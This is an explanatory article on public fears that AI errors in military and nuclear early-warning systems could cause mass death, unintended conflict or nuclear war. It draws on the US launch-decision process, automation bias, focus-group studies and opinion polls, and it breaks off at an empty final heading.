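# Fears that AI errors in military systems could cause mass death, unplanned conflict or nuclear war

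## The fear, and the military systems it concerns

Armed forces use software to watch for attacks, sort intelligence, recommend targets and guide weapons, and more and more of that software relies on artificial intelligence (AI). A common fear is that an error in this software could kill many people, start a conflict that no government planned, or set off a nuclear war. All three outcomes came up in *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024), a study that asked small groups of British adults about the subject. People with this fear usually imagine a badly written or incomplete program, rather than a machine that turns on its makers as in films. The harm would require only a mistake and a person or machine that acts on it.

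A software error does no harm on its own. For it to lead to a wider war, a person or machine must accept it as true, someone must then use force, and the other side must respond.

Suppose two neighbouring states are quarrelling over a border district. One of them uses software to analyse drone images, and the software labels a line of fuel tankers as mobile missile launchers preparing to fire (the error). A duty officer with two minutes to decide accepts the label and passes the target on (acceptance). Aircraft bomb the convoy and the village beside it (use of force). The other government knows the tankers carried diesel, so it sees an unprovoked attack and shells the airfield the aircraft came from (response). Both armies mobilise, allies join in, and within a week the two states are fighting a war that neither government wanted.

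The story could have stopped at several points. The officer might have asked for a second picture, or the bombed state might have accepted an apology, though an apology is hard to believe in such circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other parties can mistake a military error for a deliberate act, and that automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond can lead to escalation without any AI deciding to start a war.

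Mass death requires only the first three steps of the chain, while an unplanned conflict also requires the other side to respond. Nuclear war may come after all five steps, but it can also come sooner. If the error is a false alarm (a warning of attack when there is no attack) and a leader responds by launching nuclear missiles, that use of force is already nuclear war.

The evidence covers some steps between an AI error and mass death or war better than others. Accident records show errors and how people responded to them, and for conventional weapons they also show deaths, but they include no nuclear war that began by mistake. Experiments and wargames can show how people decide whether to believe a warning or respond to an attack, but they involve no real deaths. Probability models combine estimates for several steps, so they are only as reliable as the weakest estimate. Polls measure how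 many people hold the fear but provide no evidence about the steps themselves.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the double requirement they serve "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These requirements conflict because the checks needed for safety can slow a launch when readiness requires speed.

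*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from sensor to order using documents and interviews with former officials. It begins in space, where satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces; and to the command centre at the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain can pick up the missiles themselves. The satellites, the radars and the computers behind them make up the early warning system.

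Officers then have to judge what the data mean. They rely on "dual phenomenology", the comparison of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Something that causes a false alarm on a satellite's infrared sensor will seldom also cause one on radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either alone. The comparison gives less protection against a fault in the software that combines the sources. It also cannot show whether a missile is nuclear or conventional, because early warning sensors do not detect the type of warhead. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a warning could justify very high confidence but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

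If confidence is high enough, the warning teams open a conference by secure line and bring in steadily more senior people, ending with the president. In a sudden mass attack they would probably connect the president at once. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the possible strikes. Planners have prepared these options in advance, and a military aide carries them in a briefcase, the "football", wherever the president goes. According to the Department of Defense, the briefing also covers the diplomatic and legal implications of nuclear use and how likely it is to achieve its objectives. Some advisers may be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore the rest, because the decision is the president's alone. According to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, France and Russia also leave the decision to one leader, while China may require a collective body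 to agree.

A president who decides to strike picks a plan and proves their identity with a code printed on a card. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on a debate about AI in nuclear command, explains that the president gives the order by voice, not by pressing a button, and that it passes down a hierarchy of human officers. The Pentagon centre turns it into a coded message of roughly 150 characters that contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire them. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

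### Why the minutes matter

A land-based missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to shore might take half that, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out what would have to happen within those 30 minutes for the United States to fire before the warheads arrived.

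| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and alert the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
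| 10–17 | The president receives updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a decision and proves identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and transmit launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

This leaves the president about seven minutes to decide after the first briefing, which is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten. Radar data is only beginning to arrive at the time of the briefing, so a hurried president could order a launch on satellite data alone. A submarine attack is even harder to answer in time, because a missile launched from near the coast could land before minute 18, when the order goes out on Blair's schedule.

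Those minutes matter so much because of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons on a report of incoming missiles, before any has exploded. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this. France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime. The argument for launching early is that anything left on the ground may be destroyed. Silos are vulnerable because they cannot move, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also lists command links and bombers at their peacetime bases as vulnerable.

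A leader who launches on warning acts before seeing whether anything explodes, which is the only certain test of whether the alarm is true. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive it, mainly submarines. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, riding out an attack gives leaders more time and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, but the consequences are catastrophic if the alarm is real.

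Analysts disagree about how much danger the early option adds. Critics, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, think the time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack. That reply is less convincing during a crisis or a conventional war, when an attack is more plausible and the same ambiguous data will look more like one.

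### Software that advises and software that acts

Much depends on whether the software follows written rules or learns from data. Programmers might instruct a rule-based system to raise the alarm if a satellite detects a plume and radar detects a track. A learning system finds patterns in data. Its makers might show it thousands of recordings of launches, forest fires and factory chimneys until it can tell them apart, without anyone writing rules for doing so. An engineer can read the rules of a rule-based system, although a large set of rules may still produce unexpected results. Learning systems are much more opaque, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, warn that this could lead to errors that hard-coded rules would be less likely to produce.

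Military software also differs in what it is allowed to do. Decision-support software informs or advises a person, who still makes the decision. SIPRI divides it by function into systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen next, and systems that recommend a course of action. Even a system that only arranges information can make a commander more likely to escalate by what it puts at the top of the screen. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Both decision-support software and autonomous weapons can run on simple rules or machine learning, so a very advanced learning system may only sort photographs.

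A military system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. A launch system that could fire nuclear weapons by itself once switched on would have no human in the loop. Governments keep some of their use of AI in nuclear command secret, but an AI error elsewhere in the military could also raise the risk of nuclear war. SIPRI points out that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, command links and missiles, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

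Human approval protects against machine errors only to the extent that the person checks the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the duty officer did with the fuel tankers. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If the software had overlooked a real launcher, the officer might never have looked for one. People can also make the opposite error and reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Requiring a human in the loop therefore puts a person between an error and the use of force, but that person may not catch the error.

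Two more terms describe how a conflict can grow without anyone planning it. In accidental escalation, a conflict starts or grows through an event that no leader intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not know the other side had drawn, or a leader acts on false information. A nuclear strike ordered in response to a false alarm is inadvertent, because the leader means to give the order but is wrong about the facts. The bombing of the tankers is inadvertent for the same reason. If a faulty weapon had fired at the convoy without anyone's approval, the escalation would have been accidental.

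### Three sources of failure

A programme "going wrong" can mean a flaw in the code, a case the designers did not foresee, or a wrong output from a system working as built. These problems need different remedies. Sabotage, such as hackers feeding a system false data, is also a danger, but it is deliberate.

An imaginary missile-warning programme might contain a line of code that gives a distance in miles where the rest of the software expects kilometres. The programme would then place a missile's point of impact on the wrong side of a border, which its designers never meant it to do. Engineers can correct the flaw once they find the faulty line.

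Even a warning program with sound code can mistake an event its designers did not foresee for an attack. If two satellites collided and the fragments fell along paths like those of warheads, a program with no rule for falling debris would classify them as an attack. A learning system can fail in a similar way when its training data lacks such events. No training data exists for nuclear war, a problem raised in the debate that Breaking Defense covered by Paul Scharre, who led a Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons. He was particularly worried about a system that performs well in peacetime, so that its operators come to trust it, and then fails in a crisis unlike anything in its training. Designers can add simulated attacks and unusual events to their tests, but they cannot anticipate every possibility.

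The remaining kind of failure can happen even when the software works as designed and receives only familiar signals. Harmless and hostile signals sometimes look alike, so warning software will misclassify some of them. If the imaginary programme mistakes one harmless heat source in 100,000 for a missile, and examines 1,000 of them a day, it will raise a false alarm about once every hundred days. Its makers could set it to be less sensitive, but it would then miss more real launches, and a force that must always be able to respond cannot accept many missed launches. The force can, however, compare the output with other sensors and have people question it before they act.

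That last safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, as Kahn and colleagues note, the errors of present-day AI are often plausible but false outputs, whereas an older kind of fault might have been obvious. A duty officer would telephone someone if a screen went blank, but would have no reason to call on seeing a picture of a fuel tanker labelled "missile launcher".

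## What people say in focus groups

Hadlington and colleagues held their four focus groups online between 16 and 25 May 2022, each lasting about an hour. A focus group is a guided discussion among a few people. It can show how they reason about a subject, but not how many people share a view. The researchers recruited participants through Nottingham Trent University's lists of research volunteers and through social media, grouped them by age to put them at ease, and gave each participant a £10 voucher. They asked first about everyday AI, then about what AI in defence might be, whether people trusted it and when they would accept its use.

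The abstract lists 20 participants, but the groups in the paper's table add up to 21. The table also skips from group 2 to group 4, which leaves out anyone aged 41 to 50. The oldest group had only three members.

The team used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages that express similar ideas and group the labels into themes. One researcher led the analysis, another contributed to it and two more checked the results. The Ministry of Defence's research programme funded the work, and one of the six authors works at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Nottingham Trent University's project page, *Public perceptions of AI use in military contexts*, values the commission at £91,000 and mentions two internal reports for the laboratory.

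### What could go wrong

Errors came up when the groups discussed trust. A participant in their thirties complained that designers "don't think every single option through", so that a system could go "horribly wrong". Someone over 60 foresaw trouble if people left a machine to make up its own mind. In the group aged 51 to 60, one person hoped that AI "won't go rogue" and added that this was really their only worry. Another was scared by the idea of a nuclear bomb that no one could stop once someone had set it. A participant in the group in their thirties put the fear most clearly, imagining having "inadvertently started a nuclear war" because of a machine and a programme that somebody wrote.

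Hadlington and colleagues conclude that participants thought AI errors could lead to catastrophic loss of life or wider conflict, and that several mentioned unplanned conflict or even nuclear war. The quotations they print give weak support to that summary. Only one describes a war that begins by mistake, and "trouble ahead" could mean almost anything. The researchers also say that stories of AI going rogue or starting conflicts "did not feature often" in the sessions. Some participants had this fear, but the groups spent much more time on human control, trust and where to find reliable information.

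The nuclear remark makes more sense beside another from the same group. A participant welcomed the idea of an early warning system that would spot missiles heading for Britain and alert everyone, and said that if it was correct, "then great". The remark about nuclear war begins "If it's incorrect", so it seems to continue the same thought, though a different person may have said it. The worry seems to be that a system meant to protect the country could start a nuclear war by raising a false alarm. The person who mentioned nuclear war did not explain whether a leader or a machine would act on the alarm.

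### Someone to check, someone to blame

Every group wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. Participants were happy for AI to sort data, take over dull office work, scout dangerous ground or help with bomb disposal. They objected to machines making decisions alone, most of all about the use of force. They accepted AI for early warning because its purpose was protection, but they still wanted a person to oversee it.

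Participants also wanted someone to be held responsible for mistakes. One imagined an AI that chose to bomb a compound which turned out to be a school, and asked whether the blame would lie with the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or the people in the room.

Participants blamed human designers for building their own biases into machines, yet relied on humans to keep those machines safe. Hadlington and colleagues find this somewhat paradoxical, but the two views can be consistent, because the officer who checks an output is seldom the programmer who made the mistake and may well catch it. A bigger gap is that nobody in the printed quotations considers whether the officer might simply believe the machine. This is the acceptance step in the error-to-war chain, and automation bias makes it more likely.

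The same gap appears in *When AI goes to war* (Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov, 2017), in which 30 British 16- and 17-year-olds deliberated about autonomous weapons in two "juries". The jurors worried that the people in charge might have bad motives or hidden political aims, but they did not discuss whether a well-meaning controller might make mistakes under pressure or while supervising too many machines at once.

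### A machine that keeps to its parameters

Taken together, the British adults' remarks form a theory of how military AI fails, though none of them set one out. In this theory, the machine does only what people have programmed it to do. One participant said that it makes no independent decisions and only responds to the code. If the programmer sets a parameter wrongly or fails to anticipate a situation, the machine will do the wrong thing, and people may die or a war may start unless someone steps in.

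On this view, every failure happens because a person set a parameter badly or left one out. This helps explain why participants cared so much about who wrote the software and who would take responsibility for it.

The participants' account is largely right for rule-based software. A program that confuses miles with kilometres has a wrong parameter, and a warning system with no rule for falling satellite debris is missing one. The account leaves out the errors that a correctly written program makes when harmless and hostile signals look alike, but it covers the faults that programmers can find and correct.

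This lay account fits learning systems less well, and Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) point out in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* that the current generation of AI is based on machine learning. A learning system that mislabels a fuel tanker may contain no faulty instruction. Part of the account still holds, because people choose the training data and decide what the system may do. An event missing from the data resembles an option that a designer failed to think through, but such a gap is much harder to find in a learning system than in a list of rules.

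Hadlington and colleagues are harsher, writing that the participants "missed the actual purpose of AI". They base this on a definition from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. They first quote it as covering systems that cope with unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight *or* that learn from experience, but they criticise the participants as if it required both. Under the original wording, a rule-based system that works unsupervised can count as AI, and the participants described such a system quite well.

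Talk of a machine going rogue or making up its own mind contradicts the account of a machine confined to its parameters. The British adults did not discuss this contradiction, but the teenagers in the juries argued about it. One said that nobody can put a limit on a machine that learns. Another answered that people could just turn it off, and a third asked what would happen if it learned to switch itself back on. These jurors understood that learning can produce behaviour nobody specified, which the adults mostly missed. But they took the point too far, because learning a task such as sorting photographs does not give a system control of its own power supply.

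### The Estonian groups

A similar picture of AI had emerged in Estonia a year earlier. In *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines*, Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues (2023) analysed six focus groups with 53 people in total, four groups in Estonian and two in Russian. One of the team, an Estonian army major, wrote a separate account of the same discussions, *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2023). The groups met on Zoom in spring 2021 for about two hours each. Participants watched a short film in which an armed robotic vehicle, remotely controlled by a human operator, attacked a target in a forest.

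Wagner and colleagues used software to find words that tend to occur together, then read the passages in context. One of the five clusters they found concerned AI as a programmed machine. A participant said a machine simply listens to commands, and another said everything depends on the programs people put on it. Participants argued that such a machine should not have full autonomy because programmers make mistakes and hackers can break in, so nobody could trust it completely.

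Several Estonian participants wondered what would happen if a soldier raised a hand to surrender and the machine did not understand, a kind of failure that does not appear in the British quotations. The participants attributed this failure to the machine's lack of feeling and social understanding, which adding a rule to its code would not fix.

The Estonian groups also had a firmer answer about who was to blame. Pekarev reports that by the end of the discussions they agreed that whoever ordered the weapon's use was responsible. They mentioned commanders nine times, the chief of defence seven times and software engineers three times. Most of the British teenagers also held humans responsible, but mainly the engineers. The moderator in Estonia had suggested possible culprits, which may have helped the groups there reach a definite view.

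Neither account of the Estonian groups describes a fear that a software error would start a war. This is only weak evidence that the participants had no such fear, because the questions were about other situations. Participants were asked to imagine an armed vehicle coming towards them, or to say whether they would rather have soldiers or machines defend them in a war that had already broken out.

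### Films, forums and news

Some of the British adults admitted that their ideas about military AI came from films and books. One participant could not tell whether half of what they knew was real or from a screen. Others mentioned *Back to the Future*, old James Bond films and stories in which humans fight back against AI. They trusted the news media little more, accusing it of exaggeration, scaremongering and having an agenda. A few looked to internet forums or expected to learn the truth only through leaks. Many wanted clearer information, though they accepted that the armed forces could not tell the public everything without also telling an enemy.

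Researchers disagree about how much the films matter. Hadlington and colleagues had expected more talk of machines destroying or enslaving humanity, and its rarity made them question the influence of such stories. In the juries, by contrast, robots that escape control and turn on humanity were a recurring theme. Vallejos and colleagues call this strong evidence that young people draw on old cultural stories because, they say, nobody had prompted the idea. But their facilitator had told the jurors that drones might prove uncontrollable, fail through bad design or be hacked. The jurors themselves added the idea that humanity could end. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher interviewed for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, says popular culture has "huge power" over people's thinking. Group discussions can show that people mention films, but only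 an experiment can show whether films change what they fear.

Hadlington and colleagues also count as a misconception the participants' assumption that the armed forces were already using a variety of AI technologies. That assumption looks much less mistaken now. In *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, Pekarev (2024) wrote that war involving military AI appeared to have already begun in Ukraine and Gaza, and according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has since used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. The participants may still have been wrong about the specific systems they had in mind in 2022.

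The British groups met less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when nuclear threats were in the news and nuclear war may have come to mind more easily than usual. They also met six months before the release of ChatGPT, which gave millions of people direct experience of a learning system and its mistakes. People who have seen a chatbot invent a fact might no longer assume that every error begins with a programmer. The Estonian discussions are older than the British ones. Pekarev's 2024 thesis adds interviews with 18 military staff from 2021, but no newer evidence from the public.

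Researchers have seldom asked people about these fears in open-ended conversation. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI up to March 2025. Nearly 60 per cent used surveys, and only about 14 per cent used interviews or other qualitative methods. Only 29 of the studies concerned security of any kind, including policing and surveillance.

### Fear as a misunderstanding, fear as a warning

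Hadlington and colleagues treat much of the fear as something for the government to reduce. Their aims included finding "potential barriers to the implementation" of military AI. They recommend that policy ease the public's main concerns as far as possible and tackle misinformation. They reason that fears based on misconceptions could lead to too much legislation, which would hold back useful systems and harm British defence. They also warn against trusting AI too much. Several participants had asked for better information.

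AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never surrender a nuclear decision to a machine, nor blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. If that is right, it should reassure the participant who feared a bomb that no human could stop, but it is less reassuring for the one who feared an incorrect warning. A leader with a few minutes to decide has little to go on except what sensors and computers report, so a false alarm could shape the leader's own judgement instead of conflicting with it.

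The other reading is that some of the fear is well founded. As the participant in their thirties complained, designers cannot think every option through, and specialists in military AI have the same worry. Officials also want human control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch. This agreement does not show how likely the danger is, but it makes it hard to dismiss the public's demand for human control as a product of bad information.

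Vallejos and colleagues regard the fear of robots destroying humanity as a distraction, but still see dangers in military robots. They warn that promoters of these robots can explain why the machines will never become conscious and use that as proof of safety, while leaving the nearer dangers unexamined.

Better information could correct mistaken beliefs about which systems are in service, but it could not settle who should be held responsible for a bombed school, because that is a question of law and morality. It also wouldn't necessarily make people less afraid of errors. Someone who believes that every fault is in a line of code can hope that a careful programmer will find it. They would have reason to worry more if they learned that faults in many current systems can't be traced to a line of code.

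## How many people share the fear

Pollsters have seldom asked the public directly about the fears that came up in the focus groups. A direct question would have to mention a military system, a mistake, and a resulting war or mass deaths. Most polls leave out at least one of these, so they measure related worries, such as that a weapon might kill without a person's approval or that a nuclear war might break out from any cause.

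### The nearest questions

The highest figure comes from a question that did not mention armed forces. In 2023, 83 per cent of American voters told the polling company YouGov that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which wants the government to regulate AI, commissioned the survey. Respondents may have been thinking of a financial crash or a power failure, and even people who think a disaster is barely possible can agree that it "could" happen. AIPI also reported that year that 60 per cent of voters wanted international rules for military AI similar to those for nuclear weapons. That suggests they saw military AI as dangerous, but it doesn't show that they were thinking of errors.

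For its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Ipsos asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries about weapons that choose and attack targets "without human intervention". On average, 61 per cent opposed their use in war and 21 per cent supported it. Among opponents, who could give more than one reason, 66 per cent said that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line. Another 53 per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42 per cent worried about technical failures, and 24 per cent thought the weapons illegal.

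Of the 61 per cent who opposed autonomous weapons, 42 per cent gave technical failure as a reason, which is about 26 per cent of all adults, or roughly one in four. The share who worry about failure is probably higher, because supporters and undecided people may worry about it too. But some of those who worry about failure may not expect it to start a war.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on these weapons, sponsored the poll. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), opposition was the same in December 2018, when the company ran an identical survey in 26 of the countries. India was the only country where a majority (56 per cent) supported the weapons, and the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. All these answers predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion today.

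In summer 2025, a University of Maryland team had 1,202 American adults read arguments for and against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. One argument for the treaty was that the weapons were too likely to get out of control, and that nobody would truly know the risk until armies deployed them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments for a treaty convincing. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, so many people must have found arguments on both sides convincing. "Getting out of control" could mean a malfunction or a machine that defies its makers, and the British focus groups suggest that people often don't distinguish between the two.

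Psychologists came closer to measuring the fear itself with a questionnaire they designed on attitudes to AI in defence. In April 2022, six weeks before those focus groups met, 1,590 adults rated 29 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each statement began "The use of AI in Defense could", and three of the endings covered most of what the focus group participants feared: "make errors leading to collateral damage", "lead to the next armed conflict" and "lead to a catastrophic loss of human life".

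The psychologists were more interested in building a short, reliable scale than in counting worried people. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which statements people tend to answer alike, and kept 15 statements in two groups, one about good outcomes and one about bad ones. The 15 include the statement on errors and collateral damage. The psychologists dropped the statement on catastrophic loss of life because it was linked to both groups, and the one on armed conflict because answers to it had too little in common with answers to the others.

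The published results give average scores for each group of statements, not the share of people who agreed with each one. The average for bad outcomes was 3.68 among men and 3.75 among women, a little above the neutral score of 3. But this average combines errors with spying, hacking and misuse by those in power, so it cannot show how many people feared an error. The averages for good outcomes were almost as high, at 3.62 among men and 3.58 among women. On average, people who expected more harm also expected very slightly more benefit.

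### Six uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Bavarian research institute paid for the survey. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

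Three of the uses were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". None involved nuclear weapons or early warning.

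The defence system that needed no human approval received the lowest rating in every country, averaging 3.89 in the United Kingdom, 4.15 in Germany and 4.87 in Spain. Jungherr and colleagues write that average support for every use was above the midpoint of the scale in every country, but they give that midpoint as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, the figure they use elsewhere when they note that the British rating of 3.89 falls below the midpoint. That is the only average below 4, so the public in these countries leaned towards accepting most military uses of AI, but by half a point less than a midpoint of 3.5 implies.

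The averages also hide a lot of disagreement and uncertainty. British ratings of the autonomous defence system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, which is very wide on a seven-point scale and means that many people felt strongly one way or the other. Nearly a quarter of British respondents and about a third of French respondents didn't rate this system, so the averages exclude them.

Respondents also supported human control much more strongly as a general principle than when asked about a particular weapon. In Spain, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.09 out of 7, yet the system that destroys enemy units on its own scored 4.87. The word "defence" may have made the weapon sound protective, and "enemy units" may not have made respondents think of people. Polls that ask only about the principle will therefore find more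 opposition than polls that describe a weapon with an obvious use.

### Why worried people may still support military AI

Among the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, belief in the benefits of AI generally was most strongly associated with support for military AI. With the other factors held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. Hawkish people, who are more willing to use military force, were also more supportive, by 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness.

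People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. The link also held for the autonomous defence system on its own.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who see AI as dangerous conclude that their country needs it because its enemies will have it. Others may think AI is important, and so rate both its dangers and its uses highly. People who know more about AI may also be more aware of both. The researchers questioned people only once, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

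Some of the link could also come from how people fill in questionnaires. All four statements about risk and all six military uses were scored in the same direction, so respondents who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both. This habit could also help explain another unexpected link of the same size in the study, between support for military AI and confidence in international rules.

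Whatever its cause, the result is weak evidence about the fear of military errors. The four risk statements concerned lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Someone could dismiss all four and still fear that a faulty warning system would start a war.

### American polls and their sponsors

Several organisations polled Americans about AI weapons in 2025 and 2026, and some had an interest in the answers. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, presents the results of Gallup's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that aims to strengthen American competitiveness in technologies such as AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, hired the firm Morning Consult to conduct its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think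 tank that promotes innovation, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Quinnipiac University's polling centre and its schools of computing and business, which have no obvious stake in weapons policy, produced *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Published September 2025 | Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% for, 48% against |
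| Vigers and Lall | Same poll | Should it do so if other nations develop them first? | 53% for, 32% against |
| ITIF | 25 February 2026; 1,976 adults | Should the country research or deploy AI-controlled weapons? | 49% research only, 21% deploy |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026; 2,200 adults | Should decisions on lethal force involve "meaningful human judgment"? | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
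| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Same poll | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life? | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

In each poll, more people wanted AI weapons limited than wanted them unrestricted, unless a rival had built them first. The size of the majority depended heavily on the wording. In the Morning Consult poll, 75 per cent of respondents wanted human judgement in lethal decisions, but only 57 per cent rejected weapons that decide alone. The statement about judgement was easy to agree with because it only ruled out leaving such decisions "entirely" to AI. The sponsor's announcement, Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, gives the 75 per cent figure and describes "overwhelming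 concerns".

Two surveys about choosing targets gave even less consistent results. Quinnipiac University found that a majority of Americans opposed using AI to select military targets. Weeks earlier, Americans in the nine-country survey had rated using AI to identify possible targets for air strikes at an average of 4.85 out of 7, well on the side of approval. "Select" suggests that the machine decides, while "identify potential targets" suggests that a person will. Quinnipiac also telephoned random numbers, while Ipsos used an online panel of people who had signed up for surveys. Press reports that AI had helped choose targets in American air strikes on Iran may also have changed some minds by late March.

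The Quinnipiac results differed widely by age. Among the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, 69 per cent opposed AI target selection and 24 per cent supported it. Among people born between 1928 and 1945, 32 per cent opposed it and 47 per cent supported it. In the worldwide Ipsos poll five years earlier, opposition to autonomous weapons instead rose with age, from 54 per cent of people under 35 to 69 per cent of those aged 50 to 74. The questions and countries differed, so the comparison does not prove that the age pattern has reversed, but it is a reason not to treat the fear as typical of either the old or the young.

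Distrust of AI extends beyond weapons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76 per cent of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In July 2026, 73 per cent told YouGov (2026) that they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11 per cent said they did. But Vigers and Lall report that more Americans expected AI to improve the detection of military threats than to make it worse. That resembles the view of the British focus group participant who welcomed an early warning system as long as it was correct. For each military task Gallup listed, between 20 and 32 per cent of Americans said they did not know how AI would affect it.

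### When rivals build the weapons first

Support for building autonomous weapons rose by 14 percentage points when Gallup's respondents considered that other nations might build them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that this echoes how American defence officials describe competition with China. The result also suits the poll's sponsor, but it is plausible, since 87 per cent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

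The Maryland team tested a similar argument and got a different result. Its respondents read that if the United States limited itself and its allies, enemies who used autonomous weapons could gain an advantage. Most found the arguments against limits convincing, but 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

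The two findings can both be true, because a treaty would bind rivals too, while Gallup asked people to imagine that rivals had already gone ahead. Many Americans may prefer a world in which nobody has these weapons but want their own country to have them if others do. Support for the weapons doesn't suggest that people have stopped worrying about errors. An enemy's progress can make people more willing to accept the risk, even though it doesn't make American software more reliable.

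### Fear of nuclear war

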